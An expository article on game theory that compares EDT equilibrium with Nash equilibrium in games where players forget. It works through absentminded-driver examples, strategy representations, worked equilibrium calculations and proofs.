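# EDT equilibrium and Nash equilibrium in games with imperfect recall

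## What is a game in which a player forgets?

An EDT equilibrium is a solution concept for games whose players forget things they knew or did. EDT stands for evidential decision theory, which holds that an agent should treat her own choice as evidence about anything connected with it, including what she does at other times. A forgetful player sometimes has to act in situations she cannot tell apart. In an EDT equilibrium, she cannot gain by changing what she does in those situations, given that she makes the same change in all of them. The usual benchmark is Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing her whole plan for the game while the others keep theirs.

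Many of the players in this literature are teams or computer systems. A team whose members want the same thing but cannot talk during play behaves like one player who has forgotten, at each move, what she saw and did at the others. Thompson (1952) already had such teams in mind in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*. Poker programs use simplified models of the game in which the player forgets minor details of earlier rounds, which leaves more computing power for modelling the current round in detail. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), such models were a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em. Other systems forget because they must delete private data. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and erases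 what it learned about the people it turned down. The paper also considers AI agents tested in simulation. Such a test is a good guide to real use only if the agent cannot tell the two apart, which also requires it to forget whether it has been through a simulation before.

### The game tree

Game theorists draw a game that unfolds in steps as a tree. Play starts at the root. At each node, one player picks an action, which leads along a branch to the next node, until play reaches a leaf, where every player receives a payoff. At some nodes, a random event such as a coin toss or a deal of cards determines the branch instead, with fixed probabilities that all the players know.

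The last part of the game's definition divides each player's nodes into information sets. An information set is a set of decision points that the player cannot tell apart when she has to act. All nodes in one set offer the same actions, because otherwise she could tell them apart by the actions available. A forgetful player still knows the whole tree but may not know where in it she is.

Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, illustrates information sets with Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker played with only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players gets one card, so there are six possible deals. A player who holds the Queen cannot tell whether her opponent holds the Jack or the King, so the nodes for those two deals lie in one information set. She has not forgotten anything, because she never saw her opponent's card.

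### Not seeing, forgetting and losing count

Three small trees separate the cases. Braces show the information set to which each of the player's nodes belongs.

```
Coin toss:  chance --heads--> h1 {I}     chance --tails--> h2 {I}
Fork:       h0 {J} --left---> h1 {I}     h0 {J} --right--> h2 {I}
Highway:    h0 {I} --continue--> h1 {I} --continue--> h2 {I}
```

In the coin toss, chance moves first and the player does not see the result. The fork has the same shape, but the player makes the first move and has forgotten which way she went by the time she reaches I. On the highway, she drives past a row of exits that look alike and does not know how many she has passed. At each node she can also choose "exit", which ends the game.

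The formal test goes through what Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call the player's experience at a node h, written exp(h). It is the list of her own information sets and her own actions along the path from the root to h, ending with the set that contains h. A player has perfect recall if any two nodes in the same information set have the same experience:

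exp(h) = exp(h′) whenever h and h′ lie in the same information set.

If a player's experiences differ between two nodes in the same information set, she could tell the nodes apart with a full memory. Since she can't, she has forgotten something, and her recall is imperfect.

- Coin toss: exp(h1) = exp(h2) = (I). Recall is perfect.
- Fork: exp(h1) = (J, left, I), but exp(h2) = (J, right, I). Recall is imperfect.
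- Highway: exp(h0) = (I), exp(h1) = (I, continue, I), and exp(h2) is longer still. Recall is imperfect.

The condition goes back to the mathematician Harold Kuhn, whose 1953 paper on extensive games described it as each player being "allowed by the rules of the game to remember" all that she knew and chose before. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, find this odd because rules cannot stop anyone from remembering. They argue that an information set combines the information the game supplies with the information the player retains. An online chess platform, for instance, displays all past moves, while amateurs playing on a wooden board have only their memories. The complaint seems right as a matter of interpretation, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, because the test on experiences gives the same result whatever the source of the confusion. Piccione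 and Rubinstein also allow for different sources. Their driver may not know that she is at the 17th exit because she forgot passing the 16th, or because she remembers every intersection but still cannot work out which one this is.

Ritzberger's *Recall in extensive form games* breaks perfect recall into three requirements, which Schlegel and Sun's *Conditional Recall* (2025) restates as independent properties: the player never forgets what she did, she never forgets what she knew, and her information sets have an unambiguous order in time. The fork violates the first requirement. A player who sees a coin land, makes a move, and then forgets how it landed violates the second. The highway violates the third, because the information set I comes before itself.

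This failure of order is called absentmindedness, and it occurs when one play of the game can pass through the same information set more than once. The degree of absentmindedness of an information set is the largest number of its nodes that lie on a single path, which is three on the highway. A player who always knows how many moves have been made cannot be absentminded, because that number distinguishes any two nodes on one path. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) rules out absentmindedness by making this assumption. Kuhn excluded it by definition. Hillas and Kvasov recount in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall* that John Isbell allowed it in 1957, and that Piccione and Rubinstein made it famous forty years later with the example of an absentminded driver.

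### Two ways to randomize

A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set. The player knows only which set she is in, so she cannot plan to continue at the first exit of the highway and leave at the second, since both exits are in the same set. She can randomize in two ways. With a mixed strategy, she draws one pure strategy at random before the game and follows it throughout. With a behavioral strategy, she assigns probabilities to the actions at each information set and draws again every time she reaches it.

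Kuhn's theorem tells a player with perfect recall that she can use either. For every mixed strategy there is a behavioral strategy that leads to each leaf with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, gives the recipe. For an action a, let r(a) be the total probability that the mixed strategy puts on pure strategies that choose a together with all of the player's own earlier actions on the way to a. Let a⁻ be the last of those earlier actions. The behavioral strategy then plays a with probability

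b(a) = r(a) / r(a⁻),

or simply r(a) if a is her first move. (Where r(a⁻) is zero she never arrives, and any probabilities will do.) Along a path these fractions multiply, everything cancels except the final r, and that final r is the probability with which the mixed strategy follows her part of the path.

The recipe refers to *the* earlier actions on the way to a, which assumes that there is a single list of them. Perfect recall guarantees this, but at the fork there are two lists. Suppose that the player again chooses between left and right at I, and take the mixed strategy that puts probability ½ on "left, then left" and ½ on "right, then right". To imitate it move by move, she would have to go left for certain at h1 and right for certain at h2, but these nodes share an information set, so she must use the same probabilities at both. If she tosses a fair coin at J and again at I, she reaches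 all four leaves with equal probability, including the two where her moves differ. The mixed strategy avoids those leaves because she can infer at I what she did at J from the plan she drew before the game. Thompson proved that perfect recall is necessary as well as sufficient, so every game structure without it has some mixed strategy with no behavioral equivalent.

With absentmindedness, some behavioral strategies also have no equivalent mixed strategy. A driver who continues with probability ⅔ at each visit takes the third exit with probability ⅔ · ⅔ · ⅓ = 4/27. Her only pure strategies are "always continue" and "always exit", so she never takes the third exit under any mixed strategy. Without absentmindedness, every behavioral strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, which one gets by multiplying the behavioral probabilities together.

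The difference can cost a player real money. Hillas and Kvasov work through a game that they adapt from Kuhn. Chance picks one of two players, each with probability ½, and that player either quits, which costs her 1, payable to the other, or stays in. If she stays in, player 1 makes a final choice between S and D without remembering whether chance had picked her or her opponent. Under S the player who stayed in wins 2 from the other; under D she loses 2. Player 1's best mixed strategy puts ¼ on "stay in, then S" and ¾ on "quit, then D", and earns her 3/8 on average whatever player 2 does. Now let her use a behavioral strategy instead, staying in with probability x and choosing S with probability y. Her expected payoff is

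- (1 − x)(½ − 2y) if player 2's plan is to stay in,
- x(2y − ½) if player 2's plan is to quit.

These two numbers cannot both be positive, so no behavioral strategy guarantees her more than 0. She could guarantee 3/8 if she could correlate her two choices.

Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, treat behavioral strategies as the canonical choice for players who forget, on the ground that a mixed strategy requires memory the players lack in the model. *Imperfect-Recall Games* uses the same convention for the same reason. The argument is good for a single forgetful agent, but weaker for a team that can meet before each play and toss a common coin, since the coin is then a real part of the team's situation. EDT equilibrium is defined for behavioral strategies, so from here on "strategy" without an adjective means a behavioral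 strategy.

### Expected utility is a polynomial

Let μ be a profile, that is, one strategy for each player. The probability of reaching a leaf z is the product of the probabilities of all the branches on the way there, and player i's ex ante utility, her expected payoff as calculated before the game starts, is the sum

U_i(μ) = Σ_z P(z | μ) · u_i(z),

where u_i(z) is her payoff at z. Every term is a fixed number times a product of action probabilities, which makes the whole sum a polynomial in those probabilities.

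The powers in the polynomial reflect the kind of forgetting. If the player at the fork gets 1 when her two moves match and 0 otherwise, her expected payoff is U = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), where x is the probability of left at J and y is the probability of left at I. Each probability appears at most to the first power because no path visits an information set twice. On the highway, she gets 6 for taking the third exit and 0 for everything else. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives U = 6c²e, where c is the probability of continuing and e = 1 − c is the probability of exiting. Here c is squared because she continues twice at the same information set before taking the third exit.

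Randomizing can help a lone player only if she is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, argue that without absentmindedness, if her behavior is fixed everywhere except at one information set, her utility is a weighted sum of the action probabilities at that set, plus a constant. She therefore loses nothing by moving all the probability onto the action with the largest weight. Repeating this at each information set gives a pure strategy at least as good as the one she started with. With absentmindedness, the weights themselves depend on the probabilities, so the argument fails. On the highway, both pure strategies earn 0, while continuing with probability ⅔ earns 6 · 4/9 · ⅓ = 8/9, which is the maximum.

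Conversely, for any polynomial in the action probabilities, one can build a game with imperfect recall in which a player's expected utility is that polynomial. A forgetful player's expected utility can therefore have as many separate local maxima and minima as a polynomial can.

### Nash equilibrium and optimal strategies

Write μ_−i for the strategies of everyone except player i. A profile μ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy π_i of hers,

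U_i(μ_i, μ_−i) ≥ U_i(π_i, μ_−i).

The alternative π_i may differ from μ_i at all of her information sets at once. In a single-player game, the condition requires only that no strategy has a higher ex ante utility, and a strategy that meets it is called optimal. An optimal strategy always exists, because ex ante utility is a polynomial and therefore continuous, and a continuous function attains its maximum on a closed and bounded set such as the set of possible strategies. At the fork, "left, then left" and "right, then right" are both optimal, with a utility of 1. With two or more players, a Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies may not exist.

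Hillas and Kvasov point out an uncomfortable feature of this definition. A forgetful player cannot coordinate her randomization at one information set with her randomization at another while she plays. But the test of whether she could do better allows her to revise her choices at all of her information sets together, as if she could go back to before the game and rewrite the plan. A player already at an information set in the middle of the game, with her other choices already made or still to come, may not be able to do this.

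## What does an EDT equilibrium require?

EDT equilibrium does not let a player in the middle of a game rewrite her whole plan. It takes her behavior at all her other information sets as fixed, and requires only that she cannot gain by changing what she does at the one where she is. That leaves a gap. If play can pass through the set several times, does a change apply to this visit or to all of them? The answer here comes from evidential decision theory. (The E in EDT has nothing to do with "extensive-form games", which is only the technical name for games drawn as trees.)

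### A choice as evidence

According to evidential decision theory, an agent should rate each option by how well she can expect things to go, given that she takes it. It makes no difference whether the option causes a good result or only indicates one.

The driver on the highway earns 6 at the third exit and 0 otherwise. She has the same information, preferences and way of thinking at every exit, so if she now decides to continue with probability ⅔, she has good reason to believe that she decides the same at the other exits. *Imperfect-Recall Games* assumes more generally that a player who switches to a new randomized action at one visit to an information set also did so at every earlier visit and will do so at every later one.

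Suppose she plans to exit every time, which earns 0. At an exit, she considers continuing for certain. Under the evidential rule, she would then continue at every exit, drive past all three and earn 0 again. If she instead decided by tossing a fair coin, she would toss it at each exit, so she would take the third with probability ½ · ½ · ½ = ⅛ and expect to earn 6 · ⅛ = ¾. "Always exit" is not an EDT equilibrium because tossing the coin has a higher expected payoff.

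Her choice at one exit is evidence about the probabilities she uses at the others. If she decides by tossing a coin and it comes up "continue", she can infer that she also tosses a coin at the other exits, but not that it comes up "continue" there, because each visit has its own draw, as in any behavioral strategy.

An obvious objection is that a driver at the second exit can't change what she did at the first. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued in 1997 that she controls only her action at the intersection where she is. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, asked instead why she should think that a change of mind now is a single event and "no evidence about future behavior", when she will face identical circumstances later.

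The evidential rule requires only a reliable connection between what the driver does on one visit and what she does on another, not control over the past. This connection is very strong for a computer program that runs the same code each time. But a driver who regards her changes of mind as random slips, unrelated from one exit to the next, has little reason to follow the rule, and the CDT equilibrium suits her better.

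### The definition

Let μ be a profile, I an information set of player i, and α a randomized action at I, meaning a probability for each action available there. Write μ_i[I→α] for the strategy that plays α at every visit to I and agrees with μ_i at all her other information sets. The switch from μ_i to μ_i[I→α] is an EDT deviation. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, μ is an EDT equilibrium if

U_i(μ) ≥ U_i(μ_i[I→α], μ_−i)

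for every player i, every information set I of hers and every randomized action α at I.

The left side is player i's ex ante utility when everyone plays μ. The right side is her ex ante utility when she plays α at I and μ_i elsewhere, while the others play μ_−i. The condition for Nash equilibrium is the same inequality with an arbitrary alternative strategy π_i in place of μ_i[I→α]. Since μ_i[I→α] is one possible choice of π_i, every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium.

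*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) states the same condition as a maximization, in which the player's randomized action at each information set must be one of the best available, given the rest of the profile. One can test a profile by hand as follows.

1. Fix the profile and compute every player's ex ante utility.
2. Pick one player and one of her information sets.
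3. Replace her randomized action there with another one, at every visit, and leave everything else alone.
4. Compute her ex ante utility again from the root of the tree. If it has risen, the profile is not an EDT equilibrium.
5. If it hasn't, restore the original action and try the next one. Go through all the randomized actions at that set, then all her other sets, then all the other players.

There are infinitely many randomized actions to try in step 5, so in practice one maximizes a polynomial instead of going through a list.

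It may seem odd that a player who is deliberating in the middle of the game should look at a payoff calculated before it began. But a change at I takes effect only once play gets to I, so it cannot affect the probability of getting there. Nor can it affect any play that misses I altogether. Whatever she gains or loses ex ante therefore comes from plays that pass through I. If she knows that she is at I and weights each of those complete plays by its probability, she ranks her options in the same order as the ex ante calculation does. (This depends on her using that particular rule for her beliefs, which is double halving.)

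If play never reaches I under μ, her action there does not affect her ex ante utility. Every action at I therefore passes the test, including ones that would be bad if play did reach I.

### One player for each information set

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that the EDT equilibria of a single-player game are exactly the Nash equilibria of another game, in which a separate player controls each information set. These players choose simultaneously, and each receives the original player's ex ante utility. In a Nash equilibrium, none of them can gain by changing only her own choice, which is what the inequality above requires.

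If the original game has several players, the same construction gives each of them a team. Player i's team has one member for each of her information sets, and every member receives U_i. Members of the same team want the same thing, but they can't agree on a joint change of plan.

The construction turns most kinds of forgetting into ordinary ignorance. At the fork, for example, a second person now makes the second choice, and she never knew whether the first person went left or right. Absentmindedness is the exception, because a team member whose information set comes up three times in one play still can't tell the first visit from the third.

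Each member therefore has to choose a randomized action as a whole, meaning a probability for each pure action, and her payoff need not be a weighted average of the pure actions' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues' running example shows how much this matters.

### A game with three EDT equilibria

A single player has two information sets. At I1 she chooses between L, C and R, and at I2 between X and Y. The tree has five decision nodes, and the numbers are payoffs.

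```
h0 {I1}:   L -> h1    C -> h3    R -> h4
h1 {I1}:   L -> 0     C -> 0     R -> h2
h2 {I2}:   X -> 5     Y -> 0
h3 {I2}:   X -> 0     Y -> 0
h4 {I2}:   X -> 0     Y -> 1
```

She earns 5 by playing L, then R, then X, 1 by playing R immediately and then Y, and nothing on any other route. The first route takes her through I1 twice, and she must play L on the first visit and R on the second, although she can't tell the visits apart. At I2 she doesn't know which route she is on, so she can't choose X on the first route and Y on the second.

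Let each letter also stand for the probability of that action, so that L + C + R = 1 and X + Y = 1. As Tewolde and colleagues calculate, her ex ante utility is

U = 5LRX + RY.

We can find the EDT equilibria by working out the best choice at each information set with the other held fixed, then looking for strategies in which both choices are best.

*At I2.* Put Y = 1 − X. The utility becomes

U = R · (1 + (5L − 1)X),

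which is a straight line in X. If R is positive, she should play X for certain when L is above 1/5 and Y for certain when L is below 1/5. When L is exactly 1/5, every choice is equally good.

*At I1.* Now hold X fixed and write the utility as U = R · (5LX + Y). She can always earn something here. If Y is positive, R = 1 earns Y; if Y is zero, L = R = ½ earns 5/4. So at a best choice both R and the bracket are positive. She should then never play C, because moving its probability over to R would raise the utility. With C = 0 and L = 1 − R,

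U = (1 + 4X)R − 5XR².

If X is positive, this is a parabola that rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at

R = (1 + 4X) / (10X).

When X is below 1/6, the formula gives a number above 1. R can't exceed 1, so her best choice is R = 1. This is also her best choice at X = 0, where the utility is R.

*Both at once.* There are three possibilities for X.

- If X = 1, the best choice at I1 is R = ½ and L = ½. Since L is above 1/5, X = 1 is also the best choice at I2.
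- If X = 0, the best choice at I1 is R = 1, so L = 0. Since L is below 1/5, Y = 1 is also the best choice at I2.
- If X is strictly between 0 and 1, she must be indifferent at I2, which requires L = 1/5 and R = 4/5. The formula for the peak then gives 1 + 4X = 8X, so X = ¼.

The game therefore has exactly three EDT equilibria.

| L | C | R | X | Y | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 5/4 |
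| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | ¼ | ¾ | 4/5 |

The strategy worth 5/4 is optimal. The strategy worth 1 is still an EDT equilibrium because each of its two choices is best given the other. If she expects to play Y at I2, she cannot get 5, so she may as well play R at once. If she knows that she plays R at once, then at I2 she can be sure she is at h4, where Y is the best choice. To get 5/4 she would need to change both choices together, and an EDT deviation changes only one.

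The third equilibrium is worse than the other two. It is also much more fragile, because it is not a local maximum of ex ante utility. A small change to the strategy at one information set never raises utility, but small changes at both can. For instance, L = 3/10, R = 7/10 and X = 7/20 give a utility of 0.8225, slightly above the equilibrium's 4/5.

### Why testing pure actions is not enough

One cannot test a strategy by trying only the deterministic alternatives at each information set. Tewolde and colleagues show this with the strategy C = 1, X = 1.

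Under this strategy play goes from h0 to h3 and ends with a payoff of 0. At I2, switching to Y makes no difference, because h3 pays 0 either way. At I1 she has two deterministic alternatives:

- If she switches to L, she plays L at h0 and again at h1, which pays 0.
- If she switches to R, she goes straight to h4, where she plays X, which also pays 0.

So she gains nothing from any deterministic deviation. But if she switches to an even mix of L and R, she plays L on the first visit and R on the second with probability ½ · ½ = ¼, after which X yields 5. Her ex ante utility rises from 0 to 5/4, so C = 1, X = 1 is not an EDT equilibrium.

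With X fixed at 1, the utility is 5LR, which is zero whenever she plays one of the three actions for certain and positive whenever she mixes L and R. The gain also depends on her making a fresh draw at each visit. If she tossed one coin and followed it on both visits, she would play either L twice or R at once, and would earn 0 in both cases. An EDT deviation commits her to the same probabilities at every visit, but the actions she draws can differ between visits.

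None of this can happen in a game without absentmindedness, because Isbell's argument shows that one of the pure actions is always among the best choices at an information set. Checking the pure actions is therefore enough in such games, whereas one has to search all the mixtures when there is absentmindedness.

### Approximate equilibria

Exact equilibria can be impossible to write down. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, there is a simple single-player game whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, which no finite string of digits can express. Computer scientists therefore often settle for an ε-EDT equilibrium, in which no EDT deviation gains more than a small amount ε:

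U_i(μ) ≥ U_i(μ_i[I→α], μ_−i) − ε

for every i, I and α as before. To give ε a standard meaning across games, they rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

In the game above, the strategy R = 1, Y = 0.99 has an ex ante utility of 0.99. The player can gain 0.01 by playing Y for certain at I2 and can gain nothing at I1. Before rescaling, this strategy is therefore an ε-EDT equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.01. The strategy C = 1, X = 1 is an ε-EDT equilibrium only if ε is at least 5/4, which equals the ex ante utility of optimal play.

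Because ε measures ex ante utility, mistakes in rare situations count for little. Suppose play reaches an information set with probability 1/1,000, and the player makes a choice there that lowers her utility by 1. Her ex ante loss is only 1/1,000, but measured from the information set, it would be 1. *Imperfect-Recall Games* defends the ex ante measure for teams and AI agents, on the ground that such an agent should care about its effect on the whole game. It concedes that the other measure may fit humans, who may care more about how a choice affects them from then on. The choice of measure matters less for exact equilibria, where any gain, however small, rules a profile out.

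### Where the concept came from

The idea of dividing a player into several goes back to Kuhn's 1953 paper, in which a separate agent can act for the player at each information set. Robert Strotz used a similar division in the 1950s to study people whose later selves may not follow the plans of earlier ones. Piccione and Rubinstein applied the approach to forgetful decision makers and called it "multiself". They give each information set its own self with the decision maker's payoffs.

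With perfect recall, a plan is optimal if no self could do better by changing her action once she is at her information set. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that this fails with imperfect recall, because a suboptimal plan can pass the same test when each self takes the others' part in it as given. The equilibrium with payoff 1 in the game above is an example.

Absentmindedness also raised the question of whether a player should have one self per information set or one per visit. In Piccione and Rubinstein's "modified" version, the player assumes that changing her behavior now won't change it on other visits. They described the opposite assumption too, that a single self acts at the information set and expects to follow any rule she adopts now if she reaches the set again. They found both assumptions somewhat appealing but thought neither was valid in every case.

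The second assumption is close to the evidential one, but it isn't the same. Piccione and Rubinstein's own driver has two exits. She earns 0 at the first, 4 at the second, and 1 if she passes both. If she continues with probability p, her ex ante utility is

4p(1 − p) + p²,

which is highest at p = ⅔, where she exits with probability ⅓ and earns 4/3. That is also her only EDT equilibrium, since she has one information set and an EDT deviation can change her whole strategy. Yet Piccione and Rubinstein found that the single-self assumption leads her to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth only 32/27.

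The discrepancy comes from how she treats the past. In their calculation, she uses her current strategy to estimate how likely she is to be at each exit, and keeps that estimate while she considers a new strategy. The new strategy applies only to this exit and any later one. An EDT deviation also applies to exits she has already passed. Under EDT, if she is at the second exit, she treats her decision as evidence about what she did at the first, and so about how likely she was to get this far.

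Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended the modified version to games with several players in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*. On the evidential side, Rachael Briggs asked in 2010 which decision theories go with which beliefs in Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing whether she has woken before. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked the same question about games of imperfect recall in a 2022 working paper. They showed that in a single-player game every optimal strategy satisfies the evidential equilibrium condition, and that every strategy satisfying it also satisfies the causal one.

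Tewolde and colleagues built on that paper in 2023, still for a single player, and called the concept "(EDT,GDH)-equilibrium", where GDH stands for generalized double halving. A year later, *Imperfect-Recall Games* extended it to any number of players and shortened the name to "EDT equilibrium". It also restated the condition in terms of ex ante utility, so the definition no longer uses beliefs and doesn't have to specify what a player should believe at information sets reached with probability zero.

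## When is an EDT equilibrium not a Nash equilibrium?

Nash equilibrium requires that no player can increase her ex ante utility by switching to another strategy. EDT equilibrium requires the same, but only for strategies that differ from her current one at a single information set.

### Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium because an EDT deviation μ_i[I→α] is itself a behavioral strategy, so the Nash inequality already covers it. This relies on the player switching to α at every visit to I. If she switched at only one of several visits, she would be acting differently at nodes she can't tell apart. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out, no behavioral strategy describes that, so the Nash inequality would not cover it.

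To picture the converse, suppose a player has two information sets with two actions each, "left" and "right". Her strategy is a point in a square, whose coordinates are her probabilities of going right at each set. The Nash test compares this point with the whole square, while the EDT test compares it only with the horizontal and vertical lines through it. With ten such information sets, the EDT test uses ten lines through a point in a ten-dimensional cube. A point can have the highest payoff on each of its lines without having the highest payoff in the cube.

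In a single-player game, an optimal strategy is always an EDT equilibrium. The remaining questions are when there are also worse EDT equilibria, and how much worse they can be.

### Players with one information set

If a player has only one information set, her choice there is her whole strategy, so the tests for EDT equilibrium and Nash equilibrium are the same. This holds even if she is absentminded. The driver on the highway passes three exits, but they all belong to one information set, and her only EDT equilibrium is to continue with probability ⅔, which is optimal.

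In a two-player example from Berker and colleagues, Alice decides whether to trust an investment bot. If she walks away, she gets a small amount ε and the bot gets 0. If she trusts it, it runs first on a free trial and then with her money, without being able to tell which run it is in. Each time, it either cooperates or defects. If it defects in the trial, the game ends and Alice gets 2ε and the bot 0. If it cooperates both times, Alice gets 1 and the bot 2. If it cooperates in the trial and then defects, Alice gets 0 and the bot 3.

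Suppose the bot cooperates with probability p. If Alice trusts it, its expected payoff is

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²,

which rises all the way to p = 1. Alice expects p² + 2ε(1 − p) from trusting, which is more than ε for every p, as long as ε is between 0 and 1. The only EDT equilibrium is therefore that she trusts the bot and it cooperates, and this is also the only Nash equilibrium. (A bot that could remember the trial would cooperate there and then take the money. Alice would walk away, and both would end up worse off.)

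The result extends to players with several information sets, provided that no play passes through two different sets of the same player. An example is a card game in which each player sees her card and then acts once. In such games, with the other players' strategies fixed, a player's utility is a sum with one term for each of her information sets. Each term depends only on her action at that set, so maximizing every term maximizes the sum.

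### Perfect recall when play reaches every information set

In most games, a player may move at one information set and later at another, so her choices interact. With perfect recall, an EDT equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium if play reaches every information set with positive probability.

Suppose player i has perfect recall, μ is an EDT equilibrium, and play reaches each of her information sets with positive probability under μ. Then no strategy of hers does better than μ_i against μ_−i. If these conditions hold for every player, μ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof works backwards from player i's last decisions, treating the other players' moves as chance.

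1. *Her beliefs do not depend on her strategy.* By perfect recall, she has taken the same actions on the way to every node in I. The probability of reaching a node h in I is therefore r · q(h), where r is the product of the probabilities of her own earlier actions and q(h) is the product of everyone else's. Given that play is at I, the probability of being at h is q(h) divided by the sum of these numbers over all the nodes in I. The factor r has cancelled. Write V_I(π) for the payoff she expects from I onwards if she follows π from there. It depends only on what π does at I and at later sets.

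2. *The EDT condition applies at I itself.* Let P(I) be the probability that play reaches I. With perfect recall, a play passes through I at most once, so a switch to α changes her ex ante utility by P(I) · (V_I(μ_i[I→α]) − V_I(μ_i)). In an EDT equilibrium this is never positive. Since P(I) is positive, we can divide by it and get V_I(μ_i) ≥ V_I(μ_i[I→α]) for every α.

3. *Start at the end.* We want to show that V_I(μ_i) ≥ V_I(π) for every strategy π. If she never moves again after I, then V_I depends only on her action at I, and step 2 already gives the result.

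4. *Step back.* Now suppose that the result holds at all the sets that can come after I. Take any strategy π, and let α be its randomized action at I. After each action at I, the probability that a given set J comes next is out of her hands, because she doesn't move in between. Once at J, she does at least as well with μ_i as with π. So she loses nothing by playing α at I and μ_i afterwards, which means that V_I(π) ≤ V_I(μ_i[I→α]). By step 2, the right-hand side is at most V_I(μ_i).

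5. *Reach the root.* Her ex ante utility is a weighted sum of the values V at the sets where she may move first, plus what she gets from plays in which she never moves. She controls neither the weights nor the extra term. Since μ_i gives the highest possible value at each of those sets, no strategy has a higher ex ante utility.

One can weaken the assumption slightly. If the other players or chance prevent a player from reaching an information set whatever she does, her action there never affects her utility, so the proof can skip that set. Problems arise only at sets that she could reach but doesn't.

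Steps 1 and 4 both fail for a player who has forgotten her own earlier move. The nodes in her information set then follow different actions of hers, so r no longer cancels, and what she should believe depends on how she plays earlier in the game.

### Failing to coordinate with oneself

*Imperfect-Recall Games* shows the result in a small game. The player moves twice and forgets her first move before making the second. She gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times, and 0 if her moves differ.

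```
h0 {I1}:  left -> h1    right -> h2
h1 {I2}:  left -> 1     right -> 0
h2 {I2}:  left -> 0     right -> 2
```

Let x be the probability of right at I1 and y the probability of right at I2. Her ex ante utility is

U = 2xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

At I1, with y fixed, going right earns 2y and going left earns 1 − y. Right is better if y is above ⅓, left is better if y is below ⅓, and at y = ⅓ she is indifferent. The formula is symmetric in x and y, so the same holds at I2 with x in place of y. This leaves three EDT equilibria:

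- right both times (x = y = 1), with a utility of 2;
- left both times (x = y = 0), with a utility of 1;
- right with probability ⅓ each time, with a utility of 2 · 1/9 + 4/9 = ⅔.

Only the strategy worth 2 is a Nash equilibrium. In the equilibrium worth 1, the player at I1 correctly expects to go left at I2, so going left is best. At I2, she correctly assumes that she went left at I1, so going left is again best.

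The two inferior equilibria fail in different ways, which is easier to see if we rewrite the utility as

U = ⅔ + 3(x − ⅓)(y − ⅓).

At x = y = ⅓, changing x alone or y alone leaves the utility at ⅔, but increasing both, even slightly, raises it. A player who drifted slightly would soon leave this equilibrium. The equilibrium at x = y = 0, where the utility is 1, is much more stable because small joint changes make her worse off. If she raises both probabilities from 0 to t, her utility becomes 1 − 2t + 3t², which exceeds 1 only when t > ⅔.

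This is arguably a strange way for one person to think. She knows the whole tree and can see that going right twice is best. If she takes her choice at one exit of a highway as evidence about her choices at the other exits, why does she not take a switch to "right" at I2 as evidence that she also went right at I1? The definition rules this out by keeping her behavior at other information sets fixed. That assumption is sensible when the situations at two sets have little in common, but it looks rather artificial here because they are mirror images of each other.

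Berker and colleagues describe a variant with the same payoffs in which the player also can't tell her first move from her second, so all three nodes form one information set. She now has a single probability t of going right, and her utility is 2t² + (1 − t)². This is highest at t = 1, and going right is the only EDT equilibrium. If she can tell the two moves apart again, the game is the original one, and going left both times is also an equilibrium. The extra information adds this worse equilibrium because she can now consider changing one move without the other.

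For a team, the assumption is much more natural. If two people who can't communicate both habitually go left, each would lose by switching alone, and neither has any reason to think the other is about to switch. When a team like this faces an opponent, the game can have an EDT equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium, because the team can't change two moves together.

### The loss has no upper limit

To see how bad an EDT equilibrium can get, replace the payoff of 2 by a larger number M. The utility becomes Mxy + (1 − x)(1 − y), and the player is now indifferent when the other probability is 1/(M + 1). The three equilibria have utilities of

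M, 1 and M/(M + 1).

As M grows, the optimum grows with it, but going left both times still earns 1, and the randomized equilibrium always earns less than 1. With M = 100, the three values are 100, 1 and about 0.99. Rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 changes the values to 1, 1/M and 1/(M + 1), but their ratios stay the same. An EDT equilibrium is therefore not guaranteed to earn any fixed fraction of the optimum, however small. This result doesn't depend on a tie, because a player who goes left both times would do worse by changing either move alone.

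That applies only to the worst equilibrium, though, and a player need not end up there. If she can plan before the game, she can pick the strategy worth M, and nothing she learns during play will give her a reason to deviate. The bad equilibria matter more if she arrives at her strategy by improving one information set at a time. Suppose she starts with some probability y of going right at I2, chooses the best action at I1 given y, and then chooses the best action at I2 given that. She gets stuck on the left only if y is below 1/(M + 1). If y is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, she gets stuck with probability 1/(M + 1) and loses M − 1 when she does. A larger M therefore makes the loss bigger but less likely, and the expected loss, (M − 1)/(M + 1), is always less than 1.

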